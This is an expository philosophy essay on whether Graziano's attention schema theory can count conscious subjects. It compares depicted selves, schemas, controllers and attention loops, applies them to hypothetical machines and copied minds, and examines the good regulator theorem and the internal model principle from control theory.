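# How to count subjects under attention schema theory: the model of attention, its controller and the loop they form

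## What does attention schema theory say, and what does it leave open about number?

Attention schema theory is a neuroscientific theory of consciousness that Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, has worked on with colleagues since 2010. It starts from the fact that people say, with great confidence, that they have subjective experiences. It tries to explain how a brain comes to hold the information behind that statement. Graziano proposes that a brain builds a simplified model of its own attention because the model helps it control attention, and that people draw on this model whenever they report being aware of something (having a subjective experience of it).

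How many subjects a system contains is a separate question from whether it takes itself to be aware. In ordinary life nobody needs to ask how many there are, because one human body seems to come with one subject. The question arises when a surgeon cuts the connections between the two halves of a brain, or when someone imagines copying a brain into a computer. Attention schema theory does not include a counting rule, meaning a principle that would give the number of subjects for any system at any time.

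### From attention to "I am aware of the apple"

In attention schema theory, "attention" means the mechanism by which signals in the brain compete for deeper processing. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, take this meaning from Robert Desimone and John Duncan's "biased competition" account. The competition starts early, partly in the circuitry of the eye, and continues at every later stage. A signal that wins suppresses its rivals and has more effect on memory, decisions and movement. A loud or bright stimulus can win from the bottom up because it is salient, but the boost is short and a brief inhibition follows it. Goals bias the competition from the top down. When someone looks for an apple on a crowded table, the brain boosts apple-like signals and damps the others for as long as the search lasts. Some researchers use "attention" only for the top-down part. Graziano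 and Webb use it for the whole competition, which makes attention the thing that something else controls.

When a person attends to an apple, their visual representation of it is enough for them to describe its colour and shape. Graziano and Webb argue that the brain needs two further kinds of information to conclude that it is aware of the apple, because nothing in a visual representation of an apple is about awareness. They write the whole as S+A+V, where V is the visual representation, S is a model of the self as a physical and mental agent, and A is a model of attention, the relation that joins the self to the apple. The plus signs stand for linking the three models into one larger representation, whose content is roughly that I am aware of this apple. "Conclude" here means only that higher cognition has access to what is in the models and can reason with it or pass it on to speech.

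Graziano and Webb, in *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, reach the same conclusion by adding parts to an imaginary robot. They begin with a model of an apple and a language interface that searches whatever models the robot has. The robot can report that the apple is red and round, with a dip at the top. It can't say whether it is aware of the apple, because it has information about only the last of the three key words in the question ("you", "aware" and "apple"). Adding a self-model lets it report its height and that it likes Beethoven, but not a mental relation between itself and the apple. With a model of attention, it reports a "mental possession" of the apple, and if asked about the physical properties of this possession, it answers that there are none to describe.

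In *The Attention Schema Theory*, a version of the theory for engineers, Graziano (2017) points out that a phone that plays back the words "I am aware of the apple" would not be enough. The answers have to come from a rich model beneath the level of language, which is why they stay consistent when the questions change. The language interface is optional. Without it, the robot would still have all three models, but it would be more like a rat.

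*Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) divides the sentence "I am aware of X" among several models. The attention schema, which is the model of attention, supplies only the information behind "am aware of". Other models supply the "I" and the "X". The "I" is therefore a depicted self, an agent in a representation, and is distinct from the system that holds the representation.

### A caricature of attention

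The attention schema contains information that helps the brain steer attention, such as how tightly attention is focused, whether a distractor is drawing it away, and how it is likely to affect memory and action. It contains nothing about neurons, synapses or the inhibition by which active cells quieten their neighbours, because the brain doesn't need those details to steer attention, just as it can reach for a cup without information about where each muscle attaches to the bone. Graziano and Webb also compare the schema to the way the brain represents colour. An apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light, which the visual system reduces to a simple property, red, and assigns to the apple's surface.

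A model with that content and no mechanism describes a power to take hold of objects and act on them, located vaguely inside the head and with no physical means of doing either. People describe their own awareness in much the same terms. Graziano takes awareness to be what the schema depicts mainly because of this resemblance and because awareness and attention nearly always go together (exceptions come up later). This is an argument from fit, so a reader can accept the fit and still doubt the conclusion.

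Graziano prefers to call awareness, in this sense, a "caricature". A caricature has a real object, which it simplifies and distorts, and it serves some purpose, whereas "illusion" suggests that there is no object at all. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) nevertheless places the theory in the illusionist family, among views on which consciousness is not what people take it to be. He argues that if the brain did produce a feeling beyond its information processing, people could talk about that feeling only if it changed the activity of neurons, as light does in the retina, and nobody has found a receptor for feelings. He concludes that what people say about consciousness must come from some representation in the brain, whether or not there is a feeling as well.

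Critics, including David Rosenthal, object that the theory accounts for thinking and saying that one is conscious, but not for being conscious. Graziano comes close to agreeing in the 2017 paper, where he writes that "the theory emphatically does not explain how we have a subjective experience". He says it explains only how a machine comes to claim one and cannot tell the difference. We can ask how many subjects there are without settling this dispute, but the dispute limits what we can claim to be counting.

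### The loop

So far we have described the schema only as a source of reports, but according to Graziano its main job is to help control attention. Engineers have long known that a model of a thing helps to control it, and the brain uses the body schema, its model of the body's shape and position, to help control movement.

Someone is reading in a café while two people argue at the next table. A mechanism in the reader's brain, the controller, sends signals that favour the page. These signals act on a competition, which is the controlled attention. The attention schema keeps a running sketch of the state of this competition, showing that attention is weakly on the page and that the quarrel is pulling at it. The controller uses the sketch to strengthen its signals, attention shifts back to the page, and the sketch changes to match. The schema, controller and controlled attention, connected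 in this way, make up an attention loop.

The term "loop" is not Graziano's, and the diagram in his 2020 paper runs one way, from attention to the schema, then to higher cognition, then to speech. An explanation of reports requires only that path. The return path, from the schema through the controller to attention, comes from what he says about control. So the loop is in the theory, but the part of the theory that explains why anyone claims to be aware makes little use of it.

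### Two senses of "subject"

Philosophers use "subject" in two ways, which can give different counts. A subject may be a bundle, a set of experiences that occur together in one consciousness, or a bearer, the thing that has the experiences. *How to Analyze (Intentional) Consciousness in Terms of Meta-Belief and Temporal Awareness* uses the first sense when it discusses what must hold for two simultaneous experiences to belong to the same consciousness. It borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit in which a student has fifteen minutes left in a physics exam and two incompatible ideas for solving a problem. A device lets the student block communication between the two hemispheres of the brain for a while, so that each can work on one idea, and then restore it. During the split there seem to be two bundles, because no single experience includes both calculations. If a subject is a bearer,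 though, it is natural to say that one student took the exam and had two streams of experience at once for some minutes.

Attention schema theory cannot start by sorting experiences into bundles, because it posits no experiences to sort. "Awareness is not generated", Graziano and Webb write in their chapter; the brain only constructs information that describes attention. The theory does posit systems that take themselves to be aware, which gives a thinner version of the bearer sense: a subject is whatever takes itself, based on an attention schema, to be aware of something. A bundle can then be defined as everything such a system takes itself to be aware of at one time. Readers who think that experience is something more than the claim to have it will find this account too thin, and for them the number of such systems is at best a guide to the number of subjects.

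The phrase "takes itself" raises a further complication, because Graziano and Webb accept that the human self-model is probably a collection of many models, covering the body, life history, personality and habits. Nobody would infer from this that a person is several subjects. The number of self-models therefore doesn't explain why a person counts as one subject, and the theory needs some other reason.

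### One brain, one machine, one Bob

S+A+V does not supply the reason. The formula lists the kinds of information a brain needs to conclude that it is aware, and only the singular wording used with it implies a number. Graziano and Webb write about "the brain" and "the machine". The 2024 paper describes a single speaker, Bob, who looks at an apple and talks about it. Summaries by others also use the singular. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes the schema as representing the distribution of attentional resources "in the system". Each time, the writer has picked out one system before applying the theory, and the reader assumes that it has one subject.

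In one passage of the 2015 paper, the singular seems to be more than grammar. Graziano and Webb write that to attach awareness to an apple, the brain must integrate information from separate areas into "a single, larger, brain-spanning representation". This requires the parts of one S+A+V to be integrated with each other. It doesn't imply that a brain has only one such representation, and hence only one subject, because two side by side, each well integrated, would also meet the requirement.

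We also can't count subjects simply by counting the aware agents that a brain depicts. Graziano gives the schema a social use too, and *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* quotes his early work with Sabine Kastner on the idea that the same machinery computes other people's awareness and one's own. The brain of someone at dinner with three friends depicts four aware agents, but it does not contain four subjects.

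There may not always be a definite whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, argue that a case can be indeterminate between no subject and one, or between one and several. Attention schema theory seems to allow at least the first kind of indeterminacy, since Graziano expects simple animals to have simple precursors of the schema and thinks awareness comes in degrees.

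Some other theories do determine the number of subjects. Integrated information theory has an exclusion postulate for this purpose. *The Modeler-Schema Theory of Consciousness* (Heile, 2025) divides a human being into three agents, a Modeler, a Controller and a Targeter, and pairs each with a schema that regulates it. Heile counts only one subject because, in this theory, only the Modeler's schema generates qualia (the felt contents of experience), and any larger unit that includes this schema is conscious only in a derivative sense. This count depends on an additional claim about where qualia occur, which Graziano's theory does not make.

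### Copied minds

Graziano comes closest to the question when he writes about mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and running the result on a computer. In his 2013 *Aeon* essay, *Virtual afterlives will transform humanity*, he calls the result "a second you", with your memories and your way of making decisions. He went further about eighteen months later in an interview for the Brain Preservation Foundation, *Michael Graziano on The Evolution of Consciousness and Mind Uploading*. He said that copying a mind would leave "two of you", and he dismissed the storytelling convention in which the original vanishes into the machine. The original would carry on outside the machine while the copy lived inside it, and each would have its own experiences. Someone could then copy the copy, and so on, until there were millions.

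In these remarks, Graziano counts running systems rather than the pattern they share, so a perfect duplicate adds one subject to the count. (The 2017 paper describes people who "migrate their minds to new hardware", where the number stays at one, presumably because the old hardware is no longer running.) The original and the copy have separate brains, one of them simulated, and therefore separate schemas, controllers and attention. Almost any counting rule would give two here, so the case doesn't help us choose between rules. Graziano also bases the number on the separate experiences, which is the bundle sense of "subject", rather than on the attention schema. It is unclear what this reason would imply if the two ran in perfect step on the same inputs.

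Graziano next says in the interview that some of the copies could have direct links to other uploaded minds, with access to each other's thoughts. This case is harder to deal with. He does not say whether two linked minds would be two subjects or one, or whether there would be no whole-number answer. He says the prospect "challenges our understanding of individuality", and he regards the breakdown of that concept as the main philosophical challenge of the future. He may be right, but he does not explain which connections leave two subjects in place and which turn them into one, and we would need to know that to count the subjects in this case.

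Other writers have begun to ask how many subjects a single AI system supports. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) takes this problem from David Chalmers, with candidates ranging from the model itself to a "thread" that lasts for one conversation. The paper also summarises attention schema theory, but does not discuss the problem in that summary. It appears that nobody has yet defended a rule for counting subjects under the theory. The rule examined here, which starts from the attention loop, is therefore a reconstruction that takes its parts from Graziano and adds the step from those parts to a number of subjects.

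## Which part of the mechanism could be the thing we count?

To count subjects with attention schema theory, we need something in the mechanism that we can count. Graziano might object to this search, because in his 2024 paper he calls the question of where consciousness resides "poorly formulated" and compares it to pointing at one part of a car and saying that the "drive-around essence" lives there. That seems right as an objection to looking for a seat of consciousness. But people can count cars without locating that essence, and in a dark garage they could count them correctly by feeling for steering wheels.

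A counting rule may need only a part that each subject has exactly one of, like the steering wheel in a car. The philosophers Joseph Gottlieb and Bob Fischer (2024) make this point in *Counting subjects*, where they look for "reliable proxies" for subjects and leave open what subjects fundamentally are. They note that if every animal housed exactly one subject, we could count subjects by counting animals, but it wouldn't follow that subjects are animals.

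Attention schema theory offers at least four possible proxies for a subject: the depicted self, the schema, the controller and the whole attention loop. If an ordinary person has one of each, we count one subject whichever proxy we use, but the choice changes the count for a machine that has them in different numbers.

### A machine with two attention processes

Suppose a machine watches a nursery through a camera and listens through a microphone. Images compete with one another for further processing in one attention process, A1, and sounds compete in another, A2. One controller, C1, steers A1 towards a child's face, and another, C2, steers A2 towards the child's voice. A single schema, M, tracks both processes and informs both controllers. It depicts one self as aware of both the face and the voice.

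The example assumes two things. First, images never compete with sounds, because otherwise A1 and A2 would be parts of one competition. Human attention may well be a single competition, since Graziano and Webb describe it as operating between kinds of information as well as within each kind. Second, M is one model rather than two stored side by side. When a siren captures A2, for example, M also revises its prediction about A1, because loud noises usually lead C1 to change what it favours.

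The theory doesn't seem to rule out one schema with two controllers. Graziano and Webb stress that an internal model describes a thing's current state and does not just prescribe how to reach a goal. A visual model of a coffee cup can guide someone who wants to pick the cup up, reach past it or toss a penny into it. A description of attention could presumably serve several controllers in the same way.

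### Four candidates

The case for counting depicted selves starts from the S in S+A+V, the model of the self. Graziano accepts that people who claim "I am aware of X" must be relying on a model of the "I". If a subject is whatever "I" refers to in such a sentence, we should count what S depicts, which gives one subject in the nursery machine.

But suppose an engineer changes M so that it depicts two selves, one that watches and one that listens, without changing anything else, including how well the machine controls its attention. The count would go from one to two only because M depicts something different. Graziano says that people are certain of having whatever their model describes, and that there is "no reason to suppose that the model is accurate". If a model can be wrong about what awareness is, it can presumably be wrong about how many selves have it. An illusionist might reply that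 there is no further fact for the model to get wrong, but even for an illusionist there is a fact about how many systems hold such a model.

*A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* uses quotation marks to distinguish the depicted self from the subject. It describes a formal model of a conscious system, the Conscious Turing Machine (CTM), and aligns its explanation closely with Graziano's. The machine contains a simple learned representation of itself, written "CTM". One processor treats this "CTM" as conscious and broadcasts that view to all the other processors. According to the paper, the whole CTM, written without quotation marks, is what feels conscious.

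Schemas are perhaps the most obvious candidate. Graziano and Webb write that any creature that has an attention schema "should be a creature that concludes it is aware". Chandaria and colleagues similarly say that the theory requires a conscious AI system to have an attention mechanism and a descriptive model of that mechanism, and they mention no controller. If we count schemas, we get one subject for the machine. But Graziano and Webb's condition is about which creatures conclude that they are aware, and a creature with two schemas would meet it just as well as a creature with one. To count subjects this way, we have to add the idea that each schema has its own subject.

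It is also hard to say when we have one schema. We could stipulate that M is a single model, but we can't settle how many models a brain has that way. Anatomy may not help much either, because Graziano allows that the system constructing the model could be spread across many brain areas.

The best support for counting controllers comes from Graziano's reply to Daniel Dennett, who had suggested that only humans need an attention schema. Graziano argues that most mammals and birds probably have one, because directing attention from within implies "an effective controller, which implies a control model". If he is right, every controller comes with a schema, and controllers may be easier to find, since experimenters can tell from an animal's behaviour whether it controls its attention. But his inference doesn't show that each controller has its own schema. In the nursery machine, C1 and C2 share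 one, so counting controllers gives two subjects, although the machine has only one model from which it could conclude that it is aware.

The theory's own experimental work fits better with the schema and controller being separate parts than with their being one. Wilterson and Graziano (2021) ask whether "a controller of attention" benefits from access to a schema, which would be an odd question if the controller were the schema. Someone might still doubt the separation because *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of theories in which the brain makes probabilistic predictions, says that control of attention "falls upon" the schema. Taken literally, this means that M steers both processes, so the machine has one controller and my two controllers are just its output channels.

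The fourth candidate is the attention loop. Graziano and Webb compare five possible relations between awareness and attention. The two might be identical, awareness might come first, attention might come first, or they might be independent. In the fifth, their own proposal, awareness "is part of the control machinery for attention". If awareness is part of some machinery, it is natural to count the machinery and not the part. Graziano also likens the theory to a theory of spark plugs, which deals with one important component of an engine and leaves the rest to others. He doesn't mean this as a remark about counting, but an engine usually has several spark plugs, so counting the plugs would overcount the engines.

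In the nursery machine, one closed path runs from M to C1 to A1 and back to M, and another runs from M to C2 to A2 and back to M. If every closed path of this kind is a loop, there are two loops that meet at M. If parts belong to the same loop whenever each can affect all the others by some route, there is only one loop, because A1 can affect C2 through M. The right count depends on the unity condition, which is whatever makes parts belong to the same loop.

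| What we count | What the machine contains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Depicted selves | The self that M depicts | 1 |
| Schemas | M | 1 |
| Controllers | C1 and C2 | 2 |
| Attention loops | M, C1 and A1; M, C2 and A2 | 1 or 2, depending on the unity condition |

The table leaves out attention itself, which is arguably a fifth candidate. Graziano uses "i-consciousness" for attention, the consciousness that people physically have, and "m-consciousness" for the brain's model of it. He compares them to a house and a picture of that house on the living-room wall. Someone counting houses would not count the pictures, so perhaps we should count attention processes, which would give two. But attention alone gives a system no information that it is aware. A machine with A1 and A2 but no M would process faces and voices well, yet it would not take itself to be anything.

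### From the theory to one subject per loop

The argument for counting loops can be set out in three premises:

1. A system takes itself to be aware because of its attention schema. (This is the theory's own claim.)
2. A model is an attention schema only if it serves the control of the attention it models. (This is a disputed reading of the theory.)
3. There is one subject for each independent source of the conclusion "I am aware". (This is an addition to the theory.)

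Therefore, there is one subject per attention loop.

The first two premises come from different steps of the theory, which Thorat and Chopra (2026) separate in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*. Premise 2 draws on the first step, which uses evidence that being aware of something matters for controlling attention to it to motivate an internal model of attention. Premise 1 is the second step, the proposal that the information in this model also underlies awareness and reports of awareness. A reader could accept that brains model their attention to control it and still doubt that people consult this model when they say they are aware.

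Premise 2 turns a claim about what the schema is for into a claim about what a schema is. Graziano and Webb call the schema's usefulness the heart of the theory and concentrate on its use for control, but they also say that a model of attention might have other purposes. It can help someone predict their own behaviour, as when a person on a diet knows not to stand beside the desserts all evening. It can also help predict the behaviour of others, such as a lion that is paying close attention to you. A model that did only these things could count as an attention schema under Chandaria and colleagues' description, but not under premise 2.

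Evidence about how schemas arise doesn't settle the matter either. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) found that a schema emerges in an artificial agent when it is essential for controlling attention. This helps us predict when we'll find schemas, but a schema that no longer guides anything might still be a schema, just as a car key is still a key after the car is scrapped.

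The argument includes premise 3 because the other two premises don't determine how many subjects there are. Premise 3 gives the right answer for a copied mind, where the original and the copy each have a schema, and either would still take itself to be aware if the other were switched off. But one thinker can have several independent sources for the same conclusion. When a person looks at an apple, each eye could supply the conclusion that there is an apple, but only one person draws it. Two schemas might supply one thinker with "I am aware" in the same way.

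That depends on what it takes to draw the conclusion. Graziano distinguishes three stages. A person "intuits" something when the brain has automatically constructed a model of it, "thinks" it when higher cognition has access to the information in the model, and "says" it when speech machinery produces a report. If drawing the conclusion means intuiting it, each schema does so just by existing, and premise 3 looks reasonable. If it means thinking it, two schemas could supply information to one higher cognition, and we should count the higher cognition, which isn't part of the loop.

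Graziano's remarks give some support to both intuiting and thinking. He says that animals "know" of a subjective experience inside them through an attention schema, even if they may lack higher levels of reflection on it. This favours intuiting. But in the 2024 paper, a person comes to believe that they are having a conscious experience when information from the model enters higher cognitive networks, which is closer to thinking. I doubt that anyone using the theory has ever needed to choose between the two, since its usual example is one person with one of each part of the mechanism.

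If we grant all three premises, it follows that there is one subject for each independent schema that serves control. The argument's conclusion, that there is one subject per loop, doesn't quite follow, because the two counts are equal only if every loop has one such schema and no two loops share one. In the nursery machine, M is the only source of the conclusion "I am aware", so premise 3 gives one subject, but the argument's conclusion gives two if each closed path is a loop.

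A defender of the loop count could avoid the contradiction by adopting a unity condition on which the two paths make one loop. This is probably the best reply, but adding or removing controllers would then no longer change the count in cases like this one. The controllers would only make M qualify as an attention schema under premise 2, and the loop count would equal the number of schemas in use. To get two subjects from the machine, the defender would instead have to argue that A1 and A2 supply separate grounds for "I am aware", one through the face and one through the voice, even though the same model holds both.

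### Two general methods for counting subjects

The philosophers Gottlieb and Fischer ask, without starting from attention schema theory, how anyone could establish that the normal adults of some nonhuman species each contain more than one conscious subject. Birds are one candidate, because they have nothing like the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres in humans. Octopuses are another, because about 350 million of their 500 million neurons are in their arms. They describe two strategies for establishing this, which take the same kinds of step in opposite orders.

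The duplication strategy comes from Elizabeth Schechter's work on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the corpus callosum. It first looks for more than one source of experience, using the principle that if something is sufficient for conscious experience, then so is anything intrinsically just like it. People who have lost the use of a whole hemisphere are conscious. The part of a split-brain patient that excludes the left hemisphere is just like one of these people, and so is the part that excludes the right hemisphere. Each of these overlapping parts is therefore sufficient for experience.

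This doesn't yet show that there are two subjects. The second step is that experiences belong to the same subject only if they are phenomenally unified, meaning that there is something it is like to have them together. The third is to test for this unity by checking whether the contents of the experiences are jointly available for report, reasoning and the control of behaviour. In split-brain patients, contents in one hemisphere are not jointly available with contents in the other, so Schechter concludes that there are two subjects.

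Gottlieb and Fischer don't commit to that verdict, and they call the third step contentious. Tim Bayne and David Chalmers, for instance, hold that a split-brain patient's experiences could be phenomenally unified without being jointly available. The strategy also fails at the first step for octopuses, because an octopus arm isn't a duplicate of anything we know to be conscious.

In the mind-first strategy, we first show that certain processes are mental and choose a relation that holds between two mental states exactly when they belong to the same mind. We then find where that relation holds and count the minds, whether or not they are conscious. Finally, we apply a criterion of consciousness to see which of the minds are conscious subjects. The relation can't be phenomenal unity, because we choose it before we have established which states are conscious.

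Gottlieb and Fischer consider two other relations. One, from Sidney Carls-Diamante, is that the states belong to the same independent system, meaning one that can do its characteristic work by itself. The human visual cortex fails this test because it would no longer process visual information if someone cut it out of the brain. The other, from Schechter, is that states of one mind can affect each other directly, whereas states of different minds can do so only indirectly. States of one mind can also affect each other indirectly. For example, believing there is beer in the fridge can lead you to see the beer, but only after you walk over and look. Gottlieb and Fischer think that the mind-first strategy could work for an octopus, but that it needs a theory of what a mind is and a theory of consciousness before it can produce a number.

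Counting attention loops is closer to the mind-first strategy. We pick out units by the causal relations among their parts and then count each unit as a subject. These two steps are less separate here than they are for Gottlieb and Fischer, because attention schema theory supplies both the relation and the criterion for being a subject. Every attention loop includes an attention schema, which according to the theory is what leads a system to take itself to be aware, so any loop we identify also meets the criterion. This makes the procedure shorter, but if the theory is wrong about awareness, we are left with a count of control systems and no reason to think that they are subjects.

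We can also apply the duplication strategy to the nursery machine. Removing C2 and A2 leaves a working loop of M, C1 and A1, and removing C1 and A1 instead leaves one of M, C2 and A2. The intact machine contains a near-duplicate of each remainder, and the two overlap in M, much as Schechter's two hemispheric systems overlap in the rest of the body. But M makes information about the face and the voice available together. If the machine can use them jointly in its reports, reasoning and behaviour, there is no failure of unity, so the strategy gives us no reason to count a second subject.

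Schechter's direct-interaction test also suggests a count of one, because A1 can affect C2 through M without going through the outside world. The test of independence is harder to apply, since each path could work without the other but neither could work without M. However, none of this is independent support for a count of one. The duplication strategy starts from patients whom we already know to be conscious, whereas with the machine we would need attention schema theory to conclude that even the first remainder takes itself to be aware.

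### Four pairs and one subject

We have assumed so far that a schema and the control it serves are enough to make a subject. Frank Heile's Modeler-Schema theory, revised in September 2026, has several such pairings but only one subject. The Modeler builds a model of the world, the Controller chooses actions, and the Targeter selects what focal attention goes to. Each is paired with its own schema, as is the Human they make up, so there are four pairs. Each schema is an agent that regulates its partner, so it does both of the jobs that attention schema theory, as we read it here, divides between schema and controller.

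Heile arrives at these pairs through the cybernetic principle that effective regulators model what they regulate, but says that "cybernetic regulation alone is insufficient for consciousness". The Modeler's schema also converts the contents of the world model into qualia and uses them to check the model for errors, perhaps by comparing how a scene looked before and after an eye movement. According to Heile, experiencing consists in this activity, and the schemas of the Controller and the Targeter are not conscious.

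The Targeter matters most for a loop count because it allocates focal attention, which makes its schema the closest thing in Heile's theory to an attention schema at work in a loop. Someone who counts loops would presumably look for the subject there, but Heile says there is no subject there. Heile and the loop counter would both count one subject in a human being, but they would pick out different parts. This is another reason to treat how many subjects there are and where they are as separate questions.

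They also disagree about what a subject is. In Heile's account, the Controller speaks and acts, and models of the body and of personal history represent it as "I". It identifies itself with the whole human being and takes that human being to be conscious, although no experience occurs in the Controller. If a subject is whatever takes itself to be aware, the Controller has a better claim than the Modeler's schema, which does not speak. For Heile, counting the Controller on this basis would be a plain mistake about who has the experiences.

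I don't think Heile's theory refutes the claim that pairing is sufficient, because its conclusion that there is a single subject depends on a claim about qualia that Graziano doesn't share. The evidence won't decide between them soon either. Heile's proposed experiment would test whether the brain compares the whole visual field across eye movements or only the objects of focal attention, and a null result wouldn't refute the broader theory. But the theory does show that someone can consistently accept that every regulator has a model and deny that there is a subject for every pair. The claim that pairing is sufficient therefore needs its own argument, because the general principle about regulators doesn't provide one.

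Attention schema theory can supply part of that argument, because premise 1 already excludes most pairs. A model of how a system chooses its actions might lead the system to report on its choices, and a model of a limb might lead it to report where the limb is. According to Graziano, only a model of attention has the content that leads a system to say it is aware. So pairing alone isn't sufficient under this theory either, and a defender of the loop count can reject the Controller's pair without mentioning qualia. The defender still has to explain why a model with the right content adds a subject only if it also helps control attention.

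## Does controlling something require a model of it?

A loop count would be easier to defend if a schema and a controller could never exist separately. Graziano and Webb seem to give a reason to think they couldn't. They write that "an internal model is essential for efficient control" and conclude that the brain almost certainly has an attention schema. *Book review* (2020), on Graziano's *Rethinking Consciousness*, makes the stronger claim that control theory shows it is impossible to control something properly without modelling it.

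Graziano and Webb point out that a brain could learn to reach for an object without a model, by trying out muscle forces and reinforcing the ones that work. The stronger claim, that control requires a model, goes back to a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from their theorem that the brain must model its environment, but they proved something much narrower than the title claims.

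### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is the part of a system that does the controlling. Its response and the state of the rest of the system together determine an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, the rest of the system includes the bird and the gun, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Regulation succeeds when outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as outcomes become more numerous and closer to equally likely.

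The reader in the café still has the quarrel on the left, but now there is also a television on the right. Something pulls the reader's attention left a third of the time and right a third of the time, and nothing pulls it the rest of the time. The controller can push attention left, push it right or do nothing. The table shows where attention ends up.

| Pull on attention | Controller pushes left | Controller does nothing | Controller pushes right |
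|---|---|---|---|
| Left, towards the quarrel | Far left | Left | On the page |
| None | Left | On the page | Right |
| Right, towards the television | On the page | Right | Far right |

The best controller counters every pull and otherwise does nothing. Attention is then always on the page, so the entropy is zero. If the controller counters only half of the leftward pulls, attention is on the page five-sixths of the time and on the left one-sixth, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. Countering more of the leftward pulls would lower the entropy.

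The proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. An optimal regulator already achieves the lowest possible entropy, so all the responses it uses in any given state must lead to the same outcome.

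There could still be several such responses. For example, the controller might counter the quarrel equally well by boosting the page or by damping the voices, and switch between the two at random. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex, since always using the same response for a given state works just as well. This gives the theorem that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from the system's states to its own responses, meaning a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state.

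The proof assumes that the system's states occur with stable frequencies, that state and response together fully determine the outcome, and that the response can depend directly on the state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the second assumption. Entropy is low whenever the outcome stays constant, whatever that outcome is, so a controller that held the reader's attention on the quarrel all evening would score as well as one that held it on the page.

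### What "model" means in the theorem

The "model" in the theorem's title is this mapping. For the café controller, it consists of three rules: push right if the pull is left, push left if the pull is right, and do nothing if there is no pull. The controller doesn't also need a representation of where attention is. A spring that holds a door in place follows the same kind of rule, since each displacement of the door produces one opposing force, but nobody would say the spring contains a representation of the door.

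The *Law of Regulatory Models*, a dictionary entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the slogan as "must be (contain) a model". Whether a regulator is a model or contains one matters a lot for counting subjects. A regulator can be a model of a system, in the sense that its responses match the system's states, without containing anything that another process could read. Such a model is implicit, existing only in how the controller responds. An explicit model is a distinct internal state that tracks the thing modelled and that other processes can read.

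John Wentworth makes much the same complaint in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). According to Wentworth, the proof shows that a simple optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then responds to it. But two equivalent regulators can work quite differently inside. Wentworth also objects that the regulator in the proof has perfect information about the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that merely copied the state as its response could count as a model. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* is harsher and calls the main theorem "correct but trivial".

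### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which they usually trace to Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives an informal version: to track a signal well, a controller needs a built-in model of whatever process produces that signal.

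Wonham's example is the integrator, a component of many industrial controllers. A heater that responds only to the current error, the gap between the target temperature and the actual one, can't hold a room at 20 degrees on a cold day. The room needs steady heat, but at exactly 20 degrees the error is zero and the heater shuts off, so the room settles a little below 20. An integrator solves this by adding up past errors and holding the total, which keeps the heater running when the current error is zero. The total stays constant unless an error changes it, as the cold outside does, and in this sense the integrator models the cold. If the outside temperature rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need a component that oscillated at the same rate.

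The controller receives outside information only as errors. Once control is perfect, there are no errors, so the controller has to produce the right output from its own dynamics. It can keep doing this only if its dynamics reproduce those of whatever it is tracking.

This differs in substance from the 1970 theorem. Conant and Ashby mostly set aside control by error, which they call "primitive and demonstrably inferior". For example, a centre in a cow's brain generates more heat after the blood has cooled, but sensors in the skin ordinarily detect cold air first, so the cow can respond before there is any error to correct.

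An integrator is closer to an explicit model than the café controller's three-line rule, because it stores a value that a second device could read as an estimate of the cold. But the classical principle gives us a model of the outside source of the signals, which in the café would be the quarrel and the television, whereas an attention schema models attention.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, prove a version of the principle in which the model covers the whole system, including the controller and the process it controls, which would include attention. However, they explain that by a model they mean a map between systems, which exists in an outside designer's description, and they contrast it with an internal model that is an actual mechanism in the system. They also question the principle's assumptions, including the assumption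 that the controller stops depending on outside input once the system reaches its target. A controller that has to keep reacting to noise violates this assumption, and a controller of attention in a noisy café surely has to keep reacting.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes a further limit. The classical principle applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes and add up, and its nonlinear versions need extra assumptions. Attention is unlikely to be linear, since the winning signal suppresses its rivals.

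### Repairing the theorem

Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose that the café controller receives evidence about the state of attention before it receives its task, such as to keep reading, to follow what a friend is saying or to watch for the waiter. In between, it has to store information from the evidence, but it should store as little as possible. If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, any difference in what the evidence implies about attention will matter for at least one of them. The controller must therefore keep everything in the evidence that bears on the state of attention, and it should keep nothing else. Wentworth proves that an optimal regulator with minimal storage has to store the equivalent of a probability distribution over the system's states, given the evidence.

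This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model", and it fits Graziano and Webb's point that one description of a coffee cup can guide many different actions. I think it is control theory's best support for an attention schema. But it holds only for regulators that are optimal and store the minimum, and brains may not meet either condition. The stored state can also be in any code, so the proof doesn't guarantee that speech or higher cognition could read it. The theorem also requires the whole distribution, whereas the artificial agent in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* managed with a schema that held only hints about where its attention was.

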